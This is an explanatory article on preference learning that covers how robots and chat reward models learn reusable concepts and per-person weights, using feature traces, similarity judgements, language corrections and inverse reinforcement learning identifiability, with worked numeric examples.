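# Reusing taught concepts across tasks and users in preference learning

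## How concepts and weights make up a reward

Preference learning is a field of machine learning that aims to infer what people want from their choices. Someone picks the better of two replies from a chat assistant, or guides a robot arm around a laptop, and a program uses that choice to adjust a function that scores behaviour. Developers then train the assistant or robot to score highly. They learn the function from choices because goals such as "be helpful" or "carry the coffee carefully" are hard to write as a formula.

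Teaching a robot a concept takes time. Someone who has taught it what "too close to the laptop" means would rather not repeat the lesson for every new task, and a family of four would rather not teach it four times. Whether a lesson can be reused for another task or person depends on what the robot keeps from it. A *concept* is a function that scores how strongly a situation or response has some property, such as how close a mug is to a laptop or how condescending a reply is (many papers call concepts features or attributes). A reward combines concepts with *weights*, which express how much a person cares about each concept and whether they want more or less of it.

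### From choices to a reward model

A reward model scores behaviour by how much people will probably prefer it. It takes in a robot's route, or a question and a reply, and returns a single number. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, for chat assistants, engineers usually start from a language model and add a small final layer that produces the score. The score is used in place of human judgement during training, when the system makes far more attempts than anyone could rate.

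*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a reward model can be learned from little human feedback. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. As the answers came in, the program fitted a reward model to them and trained the agent to score well on it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviours with no obvious reward formula, such as a backflip.

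To get from "B is better than A" to numbers, most of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give B a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings is used to estimate who will win. To fit a reward model, the program computes the probability that its current scores assign to each choice people made, then adjusts the scores to raise those probabilities. It does this by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen option preferred). Confident mistakes add the most to this sum. A choice to which the model had given 25% adds 1.39, while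 one to which it had given 75% adds 0.29.

The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 3 for one person can't be compared with a score of 3 for another. The spread of the scores does matter, because doubling them all makes the predicted choices more decisive. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) multiplies the reward by a coefficient β for how reliably a person picks what she prefers. A careful person with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can then produce exactly the same pattern of answers, so the spread alone doesn't show how strong a person's preferences are.

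People can also show a robot what they want. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends demonstrations where they are easier, more efficient or safer than programming the behaviour or letting the robot experiment. Recovering a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Jeon and colleagues treat it as the same kind of inference as learning from comparisons. In a comparison the person chooses between two visible options, while in a demonstration she chooses one path from all those she could have taken, and the probability of each path rises exponentially with its reward. A demonstration usually rules out more candidate rewards than a comparison. In their small grid world with a rug and a goal, comparing two paths that both end at the goal reveals something about the rug but nothing about the goal, whereas a demonstration is informative about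 both. The drawback is that nobody sees which paths the person rejected. If a chair blocked the short way round the desk and the robot's designers did not account for it, the robot will infer that she prefers detours.

### A reward as a weighted sum

Even perfect demonstrations leave the reward open. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that the problem has degenerate solutions: a reward that gives every situation the same score makes all behaviour equally good, so no demonstration can contradict it. Some added structure is necessary. The same two authors, according to the short history in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), introduced the assumption that most later methods adopted, namely that the reward is linear in a set of concepts:

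reward = weight₁ × concept₁ + weight₂ × concept₂ + …

For a robot carrying a mug, the reward might be one weight times closeness to the laptop plus another weight times the length of the path. A negative weight means the person wants less of the quantity it multiplies.

In each product, the concept is much harder to learn than the weight. Closeness to the laptop has to turn joint angles and object positions into a sensible score wherever the arm and the laptop are, while the weight is just one number. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue that learning both at once wastes human effort, because one demonstration of keeping a cup away from a laptop fits many explanations. For example, the person might always hold cups upright or like curved movements. They propose teaching the concept by itself first, with guided movements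 they call feature traces, and then learning how the concepts combine. A robot that already has the concept of distance to the laptop can make sense of a single demonstration much faster.

Concepts can be reused by keeping them fixed and relearning only their weights. The Bradley–Terry formula then needs only the differences between the two options' concept scores, so finding the weights becomes logistic regression, a well-understood statistical method. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, where their reward-feature models fit a new person's weights from a few examples while everything else stays frozen.

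The saving depends on the list of concepts containing what the person cares about. People judge a robot by their own picture of the task, but the robot interprets their judgement as if it were based on the robot's picture. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the two differ, the robot may learn the wrong reward and act on it. For example, if someone steers the arm around a sleeping cat, a robot whose only concepts are closeness to the laptop and path length can respond only by changing one of those two weights.

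### Ana, Ben and Cara

A robot has to carry a mug of coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it. Route A is short but passes near the laptop, while route B is longer and stays farther from it. On a scale from 0 to 1, route A scores 0.8 for closeness to the laptop and 0.2 for path length, and route B scores 0.1 for closeness and 0.5 for length.

Ana worries about the laptop, so her weights are −2 for closeness to it and −1 for length. Route A's reward is −2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = −1.8, and route B's is −0.7. Route B's reward is 1.1 points higher, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 75% chance that Ana prefers it. Ben dislikes long routes as much as Ana does but cares little about the laptop. His weights are −0.2 and −1, so he slightly favours route A, and the chance that he prefers route B is 46%.

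Cara has the same weights as Ana, but she counts closeness only when the mug is full, because an empty mug cannot spill. When the mug is empty, only path length counts for Cara, and route B's chance is 43%.

| Person | Mug | Score of A | Score of B | Lead of B | Chance of preferring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | full or empty | −1.8 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 75% |
| Ben | full or empty | −0.36 | −0.52 | −0.16 | 46% |
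| Cara | full | −1.8 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 75% |
| Cara | empty | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 43% |

The robot can adapt from Ana to Ben by keeping Ana's concept of closeness and changing its weight from −2 to −0.2. Changing the weights does not work for Cara, because her choices depend on whether the mug is full. Ana's concept gives each route the same score whether or not there is coffee in the mug, so any fixed weights yield the same prediction in both cases. A program that fits a single weight to equal numbers of Cara's full-mug and empty-mug choices will predict about 59% for both, which is too low for the full mug and too high for the empty one. More data of the same kind will not help, but changing the concept will, for example to closeness multiplied by how full the mug is. Ana's original weights then reproduce Cara's behaviour exactly.

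### Weights, saliency and meaning

Ben differs from Ana in his weights, while Cara differs from Ana in *saliency*, which is how much a concept matters in given circumstances. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) bases its method on separating weights from saliency, using "calibrated features", which are concept scores that adjust to the circumstances. In the paper's example, a robot's distance from a stove is irrelevant while the stove is cold and becomes important as it heats up, whether a person puts safety or speed first. The person's priorities have not changed, so the robot does not need to learn a whole new reward for the hot stove.

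People may also differ in what the concept means. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, has the same weights as Ana but a different idea of "getting too close to the laptop". For Ana it depends on distance across the desk, while for Dan it covers any place from which a spill could reach the keyboard. Route A runs close behind the raised screen, which would catch the coffee, so Dan scores it at 0.1. Route B runs further away but in front of the open keys, so he scores it at 0.6. He has only a 21% chance of preferring route B. If the robot keeps Ana's concept and leaves the weight on path length unchanged, it can match this figure only with a weight on closeness of about +1.4. That weight wrongly implies that Dan likes having mugs near his laptop, and the robot will act on it at the next desk.

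Differences of this kind are probably common. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that even ordinary nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning in the population. The study dealt with animals and politicians, so the numbers do not transfer to laptops. It also found that people wrongly expect others to share their own variant. This is more troubling for reuse, because it suggests that neither Ana nor Dan would think to mention the difference.

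Overall choices are a poor guide to which of these differences is present. Cara is indistinguishable from Ana when the mug is full, and when it is empty, her 43% is so close to Ben's 46% that it would take thousands of answers about this pair of routes to separate them. A robot that asks about only one state of the mug will therefore mistake Cara for Ana or Ben. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that forcing people to pick one of two options can conceal that some of them have no preference. Two people who choose differently may therefore disagree, or neither may have a preference.

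The same distinctions apply to a chat assistant that scores its replies for "condescending tone". If one user minds condescension much more than another, their weights differ. A nurse may resent having basic terms explained when she asks about medication but welcome such explanations when she asks about her tax return. For her, the saliency of the concept varies with the subject. Some users find "Great question!" condescending, while others find it polite. Changing the weight will not satisfy both groups, because they disagree about which replies are condescending.

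Asking users two questions instead of one can show whether they disagree about a concept or about how much it matters. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' replies, separates perception (how a judge compares two replies on a single attribute) from prioritization (how much that attribute counts towards the verdict), and collects the attribute comparisons separately from the overall verdicts. With human users, a developer would ask which reply is more condescending and then which one they prefer. Users who agree on the first answer but not the second differ in weights or saliency, while users who consistently disagree on the first do not share the concept. The judges in that study are AI systems, however, and people may be less willing to answer two questions about each pair of replies.

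### Reuse across tasks and across people

A concept can be reused across tasks or across people. Reuse across tasks applies one person's concept in a new situation. For example, Ana taught closeness with a mug on a desk, and the robot now carries a vase through her kitchen. She probably still means the same thing by the word, but its saliency may change, since a dry vase threatens a laptop differently from coffee. The scoring function may also be wrong on objects and rooms that were not in its training data. When the concept is instead reused for other people in the same situation, the scoring function works as well as it did for Ana, but Ben needs new weights and Dan needs a new concept. Success in one kind of reuse is therefore no evidence of success in the other.

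A calculation by Barreto and colleagues shows the appeal of reusing concepts across people. If 51% of users prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other, a system that does not distinguish between users can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% dissatisfied every time, or it can give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. Giving each user their own weights avoids both outcomes, provided that the concepts being weighted suit everyone.

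Those underlying functions are of two kinds. A *taught concept* is a named function that a person deliberately teaches through examples, comparisons or words. A *shared component* is an unnamed scoring function that a program extracts from many people's choices and then uses for all of them. Barreto and colleagues use shared components and see the lack of names as an advantage, because people often cannot explain why they prefer one reply to another, and this method only requires them to choose.

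A shared component may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, because many different sets of components can produce the same scores. For example, replacing Ana's two concepts with "closeness plus length" and "closeness minus length", weighted −1.5 and −0.5, leaves every route's score unchanged. Her choices fit both descriptions equally well, so they can't identify closeness as a separate concept unless training adds some further constraint. Ana identified it directly when she taught it. Naming the concept also helps Dan, who can see that "too close to the laptop" ignores the keyboard, and object. If a component has no name, he can change how much it counts for him but has no obvious way to say what is wrong with it.

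## How a person teaches a system one concept

Full demonstrations are a slow way to teach a robot what "too close to the laptop" means, because they mix the concept with everything else Ana wants. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues ruled out having people label arm positions with numbers, such as 0.8 for one and 0.3 for another, because a robot would need a very large number of labels and people are bad at putting precise numbers on their preferences. People are better at putting things in order, and most ways of teaching a concept rely on this ability.

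### Feature traces

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) asked teachers for feature traces, which are movements along which the concept steadily weakens. To give one, Ana moves the arm by hand to a point directly above the laptop, where closeness is strongest, then guides it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. The robot records its position as it moves. She repeats this in other directions and from other heights so that the traces cover the space around the laptop.

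Each trace contains many comparisons. If it has 11 recorded positions, the first is closer to the laptop than the other ten, the second is closer than the remaining nine, and so on, which makes 55 ordered pairs. Ana did not have to judge each pair separately. In the 2022 experiments, the average trace had 31 positions, and a trace of that length yields 465 pairs.

A small neural network maps a position s to a score φ(s). The program trains this network like a reward model, with φ in place of the reward. In the Bradley–Terry formula, P is now the probability that one position has more of the concept than another, regardless of which one Ana prefers. Minimising the sum of −log P over all the pairs pushes the score of the earlier position in each pair above that of the later one. The formula tolerates some error, so an occasional wobble of the hand back towards the laptop does little harm.

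This ordering loss does not compare scores between traces. If two traces both start above the laptop and end at a safe distance, the network could still score one from 5 down to 3 and the other from 2 down to 0, since each would be in perfect order. The program therefore adds a second loss for pairs of starting points and pairs of end points, which should have equal scores. For each pair it sums −log P in both directions. The sum is lowest, at 1.39, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.63 for a gap of one point and 3.10 for a gap of three. Ten traces supply 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends. Afterwards the program rescales the concept so that its weight is comparable with those of other concepts.

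The teacher sets the top and bottom of a concept's scale by choosing where the traces begin and end, whereas a reward has no natural zero. If Ben is comfortable at 15 centimetres and Ana only at 30, his traces will stop sooner and teach a narrower concept. If Ben reuses the function Ana taught, it will therefore include some of her preference before anyone sets a weight. A teacher who can't start at the top or finish at the bottom can use a percentage to tell the robot, for example, that a trace starts at half strength.

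### Six concepts and twelve novices

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints. An expert who knew the algorithm taught it six concepts.

| Concept | What it scores | Traces collected |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the robot's hand above the table | 20 |
| Coffee | How far the cup tilts from upright | 20 |
| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 30 cm | 20 |
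| Moved laptop | The same, with the laptop in a new place at test time | 40 |
| Proxemics | Closeness to a person, counting more in front than at the side | 20 |
| Between objects | Closeness to two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them | 40 |

The researchers compared the learned scores with an exact formula for each concept at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. The network learned "table" and "laptop" well from four traces. "Between objects" needed more, and even then the network learned its general shape without the finer detail. The moved laptop was harder than the ordinary one because the network could not simply memorise a region of the desk, and the researchers collected twice as many traces for it.

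They also had trouble training the network on the hand's position and orientation together, because the two were correlated in the data, so they gave it only one or the other. An expert had therefore already decided whether each concept was about where the hand is or which way it points. Ana would not know she had to make that decision.

Twelve people new to the method then tried it in a simulator, dragging a simulated arm with a mouse because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Each practised on one concept, saw what the robot had learned, and then taught "table", "laptop" and "proxemics" with ten traces per concept. The resulting concepts were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The remaining gap between novices and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with so few people this is weak evidence that the gap was zero, and the researchers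 expected some loss. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give and found the mouse frustrating.

All twelve participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which concepts to teach. But someone who has just grabbed the robot's arm in alarm has to work out for herself what she was trying to protect. She may also care about something like comfort, which has no obvious place for a trace to begin, so the method is best suited to concepts that people can point to.

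Where the traces worked, they made the reward easier to learn. In three tasks, the robot already had two concepts and learned a third from traces. It then recovered a more accurate reward than a deep network trained on full demonstrations, even though an average demonstration contained about twice as many recorded positions as a trace. This was still true when novices supplied the traces by mouse and an expert supplied the demonstrations on the real arm. The 2022 paper also reports tests in which every concept was taught from scratch. Traces still did better most of the time, but the results with novice teachers were less clear.

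### How the robot detects a missing concept

Ana will only teach a concept if somebody notices that the robot lacks it. In the 2021 method, the robot infers this from a correction, which is a push on its arm while it is moving. The idea comes from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). Earlier methods fixed the coefficient β, which describes how reliably a person acts on her preferences, but in the 2020 method the robot estimates β from what the person does. The estimate is high if some combination of weights makes her input look sensible, and low if none does. When it is low, she probably cares about something that is not on the robot's list.

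Suppose Ana pushes the arm around a sleeping cat, and the robot knows only closeness to the laptop and path length. It calculates how her push changed those two quantities, and then finds the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount. Its confidence in its own list of concepts is

confidence ∝ 1 / (‖Ana's push‖² − ‖gentlest equivalent push‖²)

If the squared strength of Ana's push is 10 and that of the gentlest push the known concepts required is 9, the difference is 1, and she was probably aiming at a known concept. If the gentlest push has a squared strength of only 2, the difference is 8 and the confidence is an eighth as high. She pushed much harder than the known concepts required, so she was probably aiming at something else.

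When the confidence falls below a preset threshold, the robot asks for traces. It learns the new concept and adds it to the list with a weight of zero. Then it uses the push it could not explain to adjust that weight and plans a new route, so Ana doesn't have to repeat the correction.

The test can go wrong in both directions. A clumsy push lowers the confidence even when no concept is missing. The robot can also miss a real gap when the concepts it knows happen to explain the input fairly well, which Bobu and colleagues regard as the more fundamental limitation. This second problem grows with the number of concepts, because a robot that knows many can find some explanation for almost any single push. It then needs a lot of varied input to reveal that no single explanation fits all of it.

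Dan worries about spills reaching the keyboard. Ana's concept can reproduce his choice between two routes, though with an absurd weight of +1.4. A robot that reused her concept for Dan and saw only that choice would have no reason to ask him anything.

### Judging which behaviours are alike

A feature trace requires a teacher who can isolate the concept and move a robot arm along it. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removed both requirements by showing people three robot movements and asking which two were most alike. Two movements may look quite different on the screen, but if Ana considers them similar because both stay low and far from the laptop, her answer reveals what she pays attention to.

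The program represents each movement as a point in an abstract space and adjusts the points to bring similar movements close together. For each answer, the squared distance between the two similar movements should be smaller than the squared distance from either of them to the odd one out, by at least a set margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and the squared distance between the similar movements is 0.5. A squared distance of 2 to the odd one out then incurs no penalty, while a squared distance of 1 incurs a penalty of 0.5, and the program shifts the points to reduce it. The coordinates then serve as the concepts in a reward, and each person gives her own preferences by choosing between two movements at a time.

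The questions are easy to ask, but the program needs many of them. With simulated answers about a robot arm and four relevant concepts, the method did no better than an untrained network after 100 questions, but after 1,000 it beat all the alternatives in the comparison. In a separate study, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions about a simpler scene with two concepts, and the researchers pooled the answers. A network trained on them predicted the true concepts about twice as well as an untrained one. It also helped predict people's preferences, although the benefit was much smaller than in simulation.

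The researchers then trained the space on data from nine people, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each participant. The held-out users' preferences were almost as easy to predict as those of people included in the training. This is encouraging for reuse across people, but the researchers had told all ten participants which two concepts mattered, so the test provides little evidence about people who notice different things.

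Similarity judgements are more ambiguous than traces. Some participants did not know how to answer when two movements matched in height but differed in distance from the laptop. The answer depends on which concept the person considers more important, so her weights affect what should be a neutral description. The coordinates also have no names, and there were signs that the program had blended the two concepts. A family could share such a space, but nobody could identify which part of it represents "too close to the laptop".

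Ordinary preference comparisons require even less of the teacher, who need not be deliberately teaching anything, but they also reveal less about what she means. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) started with four hand-written driving concepts, such as staying in lane, and used a network to add a fifth from each driver's choices between simulated manoeuvres. Fifteen drivers answered 100 questions each. Predictions improved for all but one of them, by 2% to 21%. The researchers had to plot the fifth concept's values to find out what it measured. For one driver, it peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, which the hand-written concepts already covered less sharply.

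### Labelling the attributes of a reply

For chat assistants, the equivalent of a trace is a direct comparison of two replies on one attribute, such as honesty or readability. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built around ten such attributes, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. One part of the model scores a reply on all ten, and another sets the weight of each score based on the user's question. The reward is the weighted sum, so a reply can affect it only through the ten named scores. Because the weights change with the question, the model can in principle represent the preferences of the nurse who resents basic explanations about medication but welcomes them about tax.

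Giving ten extra judgements for every pair of replies would take a lot of work, so the program selects the judgements with the highest expected information gain. Suppose two versions of the model fit the data so far equally well. One gives a 95% probability that reply A is more honest, and the other gives a 95% probability that reply B is. A single label will largely settle which version is right, and the expected gain is about 0.71 bits. If both versions instead give each reply a 50% probability of being more honest, the overall prediction is just as uncertain, but the label will not help to choose between the versions, so the expected gain is zero.

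The researchers used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four replies each, and let the program request 320 labels per round. Over five runs, choosing labels by expected information gain improved the accuracy of the attribute scores faster than choosing at random or by two other rules. The overall preference predictions were about equally accurate under every rule. Choosing labels this way would therefore have helped little if a developer only wanted to predict which reply people will choose, but it is useful to someone who wants to inspect the "honesty" score or reuse it elsewhere.

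GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged the ten attributes in place of people, and the researchers computed the overall preferences as a weighted sum of its judgements. Because those preferences depended only on the ten attributes, the experiment cannot show whether ten are enough to capture what people care about. The extra labels also helped little when the researchers built the reward model on a newer language model that had probably been trained on UltraFeedback.

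### Corrections in words

Teaching a concept takes the least effort when the person can just say a sentence. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that edits a robot's list of concepts when someone complains. If Ana says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model first checks whether the current list can account for the complaint. If it can't, the model names a new concept and writes the code that computes it. It then infers the intention behind the words and may broaden the concept from laptops to all electronic devices. Finally, it removes concepts that seem irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations.

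Earlier systems performed only one of these operations. The researchers compared FLEX with a system that can only add concepts, one that starts with an exhaustive list and can only remove concepts, and one that asks the language model to rewrite the whole list in one step. They used small grid worlds in which a robot had to avoid things such as hot appliances. A score of 1 means the best possible route and 0 the worst.

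| What is wrong with the list | Only adds | Only removes | Rewrites in one step | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concept is missing | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| A concept is too narrow | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| An irrelevant concept is present | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All of these | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The one-step rewrite scored lower than FLEX even though both used GPT-4o, which suggests that FLEX's separate steps help. In longer trials, a simulated arm was corrected five times, and the objects changed between corrections. FLEX usually found the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other systems accumulated irrelevant concepts and got worse.

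Twelve people then typed their own corrections for three of the systems. They rated FLEX higher than the add-only system on task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. Against the remove-only system, the only significant difference was in understanding. The researchers had assigned the preferences, all sensible ones such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They acknowledge that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and that it ignores the part of a correction about how much something should matter. For example, FLEX takes "Stay even further away from the laptop" to mean only that the laptop matters, which it had already learned.

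Describing a concept in a sentence takes the teacher little effort because the language model fills in whatever the sentence leaves out. Ana's traces show the robot where closeness begins and ends, but her sentence doesn't, so the code has to set those limits. If Ana and Dan both said "Don't get too close to the laptop", they would receive the same function, although they mean different things by it. A more capable model may guess better on average, but it would still receive the same sentence from both of them.

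### What the teacher leaves out

People can also explain in words which known concepts led to a choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two mushrooms that differed in properties such as colour, shape and smell. People also said which mushroom was better on each property and described what had mattered to them. The program treated any property they did not mention as irrelevant. It then swapped the irrelevant properties between the two mushrooms in every combination and recorded the same preference for each new pair. If someone mentions two of six properties and the mushrooms differ in the other four, one answer yields 15 additional comparisons.

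In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, the program needed fewer answers to learn an accurate reward from these fuller replies than from plain choices. The advantage was largest when only one property mattered. People who gave the fuller replies did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only chose. People who compared the mushrooms property by property but gave no description found the task harder and took longer, even though they had less to do than those who gave the fuller replies. With groups this small, this difference may be due to chance.

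It is risky to assume that a feature is irrelevant because the person didn't mention it. Suppose Ana compares route C, with closeness 0.3 and length 0.2, with route D, with closeness 0.5 and length 0.7. Her weights of −2 on closeness and −1 on length give C a reward of −0.8 and D a reward of −1.7. She picks C and explains that it stays farther from the laptop. The program concludes that length is irrelevant, swaps the two lengths and records that she still prefers C. But C's reward is now −1.3 and D's is −1.2, so she would slightly prefer D.

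A demonstration alone can't show whether someone doesn't care about a concept or just wasn't paying attention to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and lets it pass at varying distances from a laptop. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been too busy with the cup. In their model, a concept's influence on a demonstration depends on its weight, meaning how much she cares about it, multiplied by the attention she paid to it. If either is zero, the concept has no influence, so the two cases look the same.

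Demonstrations can still help the robot identify which concepts to ask about. A concept that the teacher controlled takes similar values in every demonstration, while one that she neglected or did not care about varies widely. What counts as wide depends on the concept, so the robot compares the variation with that in simulated runs where it did or did not pursue the concept. A language model screens out concepts that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then tells the teacher, for example, that it is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take this distance into account.

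Asking for new demonstrations sends people back to a task they have already found difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) later replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two routes. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught concepts, discards its estimates for neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. It then picks the most informative question, which tends to be a choice between routes that differ in the neglected concept. It can also tell the person which concept to concentrate on.

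In simulation, the robot started with ten imperfect demonstrations in one of two scenes, which neglected one or two of the four relevant concepts. The new method improved the quality of the robot's routes by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard way of choosing questions. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people who answered ten questions per task, the better questions and the explanations each led to significantly better rewards, and combining them helped more. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who had guided the arm by hand. The difference in overall workload was not significant.

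The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected concepts, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with real people when the robot has to identify those concepts itself. The simulations indicate that identifying the wrong concepts sets the robot back at first, because it discards a good estimate and has to relearn it.

Directing attention to one concept also had a drawback. When only one concept was neglected, the simulated robot improved quickly and then got worse as the guided questions continued. For instance, it kept learning about distance to the person but not about how to balance that distance against the laptop. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named concept over the others. Targeted questions also require the robot to already have a scoring function for the concept. They can reveal that Ana cares about the laptop, but if the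 function is wrong, she still has to teach the robot a correct one.

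## Carrying a taught concept to new tasks, objects and circumstances

Suppose a robot has learned what Ana means by "too close to the laptop" and how much she cares about it. She then wants it to work in another room, beside a hot stove, or around a tablet she never mentioned. In another room, the robot's actions may have different results. The stove's heat changes how much a concept matters, and it is unclear whether the concept covers the tablet.

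### Opposite rewards behind the same behaviour

Researchers have long hoped that a reward would be easier to reuse than the behaviour it explains. A copied movement can fail once someone moves the furniture, whereas a robot that knows what its teacher wants can plan a new one. But several rewards can explain the same behaviour in the room where the robot was taught, and they may lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

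Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a robot on a grid. The floor is slippery, so a robot that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. These two rewards fit their example:

| Where the robot ends up | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
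|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |

Under both rewards, trying to go right earns 1 on average, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. An observer therefore can't tell which reward the robot is pursuing on this floor, however long they watch. On a dry floor, where every attempt succeeds, the robot goes right under Reward 1 and left under Reward 2.

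A second ambiguity comes from shifting reward between earlier and later steps. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that the best behaviour stays the same if

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ is any function of the state, and the discount factor γ is the present value of one point of reward that arrives a step later. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot can go to the table directly or by way of the counter. Someone adds 90 points for going to the counter and subtracts 100 for going on to the table. The deduction comes one step later, so at the start it is worth −90 and the two changes cancel. With a discount factor of 0.8, the deduction is worth only −80, so the route by way of the counter gains 10 points.

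The extra terms also cause trouble when actions lead to new places, because they reflect where each action used to lead. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning rewards that depend only on the current state. They proved that such a reward carries over to any dynamics (the rules for what each action leads to) if the person's true reward also depends only on the state and the original environment meets a technical condition. Closeness to the laptop depends only on the state, specifically where the mug is. The effort of a movement also depends on the action, so the guarantee no longer applies if Ana's reward includes it.

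No guarantee is possible without such restrictions. Skalse and Abate prove that, under three standard models of how people choose actions, a learned reward can be as wrong as their measure allows if the dynamics of even one state differ. The same can happen if the discount factor differs at all, except in environments where actions make no difference. Limiting the candidate rewards removes some of these cases. For example, the ambiguity on the slippery floor disappears if rewards may depend on the robot's square and the action it attempts, but not on where it ends up.

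### Learning from two environments

Another remedy is to watch people pursue the same goal in more than one environment. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this settles the reward. They assume an expert who maximises her reward plus a bonus for varying her actions, so that she takes better actions more often but not always. Her reward for action a in state s then satisfies

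r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and λ is the strength of the bonus. The value v(s) is how good it is for her to be in state s, counting everything that follows. Nobody observes v, and any choice of v gives a reward that explains her behaviour perfectly, so observing her in one environment leaves one unknown number for every state.

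A second environment gives another formula for the same r(s, a), with its own unknown values. Setting the two formulas equal for every state and action produces a system of linear equations with two unknowns per state. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes no behaviour. The experts' behaviour therefore determines the reward up to a constant if and only if

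number of independent equations = 2 × number of states − 1

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch had found an equivalent condition in 2021, but it was hard to check. Checking the new version only requires computing the rank of a matrix. In a 100-square grid, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward from two simulated experts whose moves went astray to different degrees. They also recovered it in the same grid from two experts who differed only in how heavily they discounted the future.

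The method can't identify the whole reward, however many experts it observes, if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the expert does, such as the weather. Any reward that fits the earlier experts will still produce optimal behaviour in a new environment if watching an expert there would rule out no further rewards. In a grid with random wind, observing four experts under different wind patterns was enough to act optimally under any other pattern, although the experts' full reward remained unknown.

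Known concepts can remove the ambiguity altogether. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates by itself. The model had 400 states, so identifying the reward required 799 independent equations, but there were only 552. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), they could recover it exactly. This result is a mathematical argument for teaching concepts before weights, provided that the list of concepts is complete.

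The rank condition also assumes that researchers know exactly how often the expert takes each action. In practice, they have a limited number of demonstrations and accept any reward under which these look nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this approach can fail badly even with only two states and two actions.

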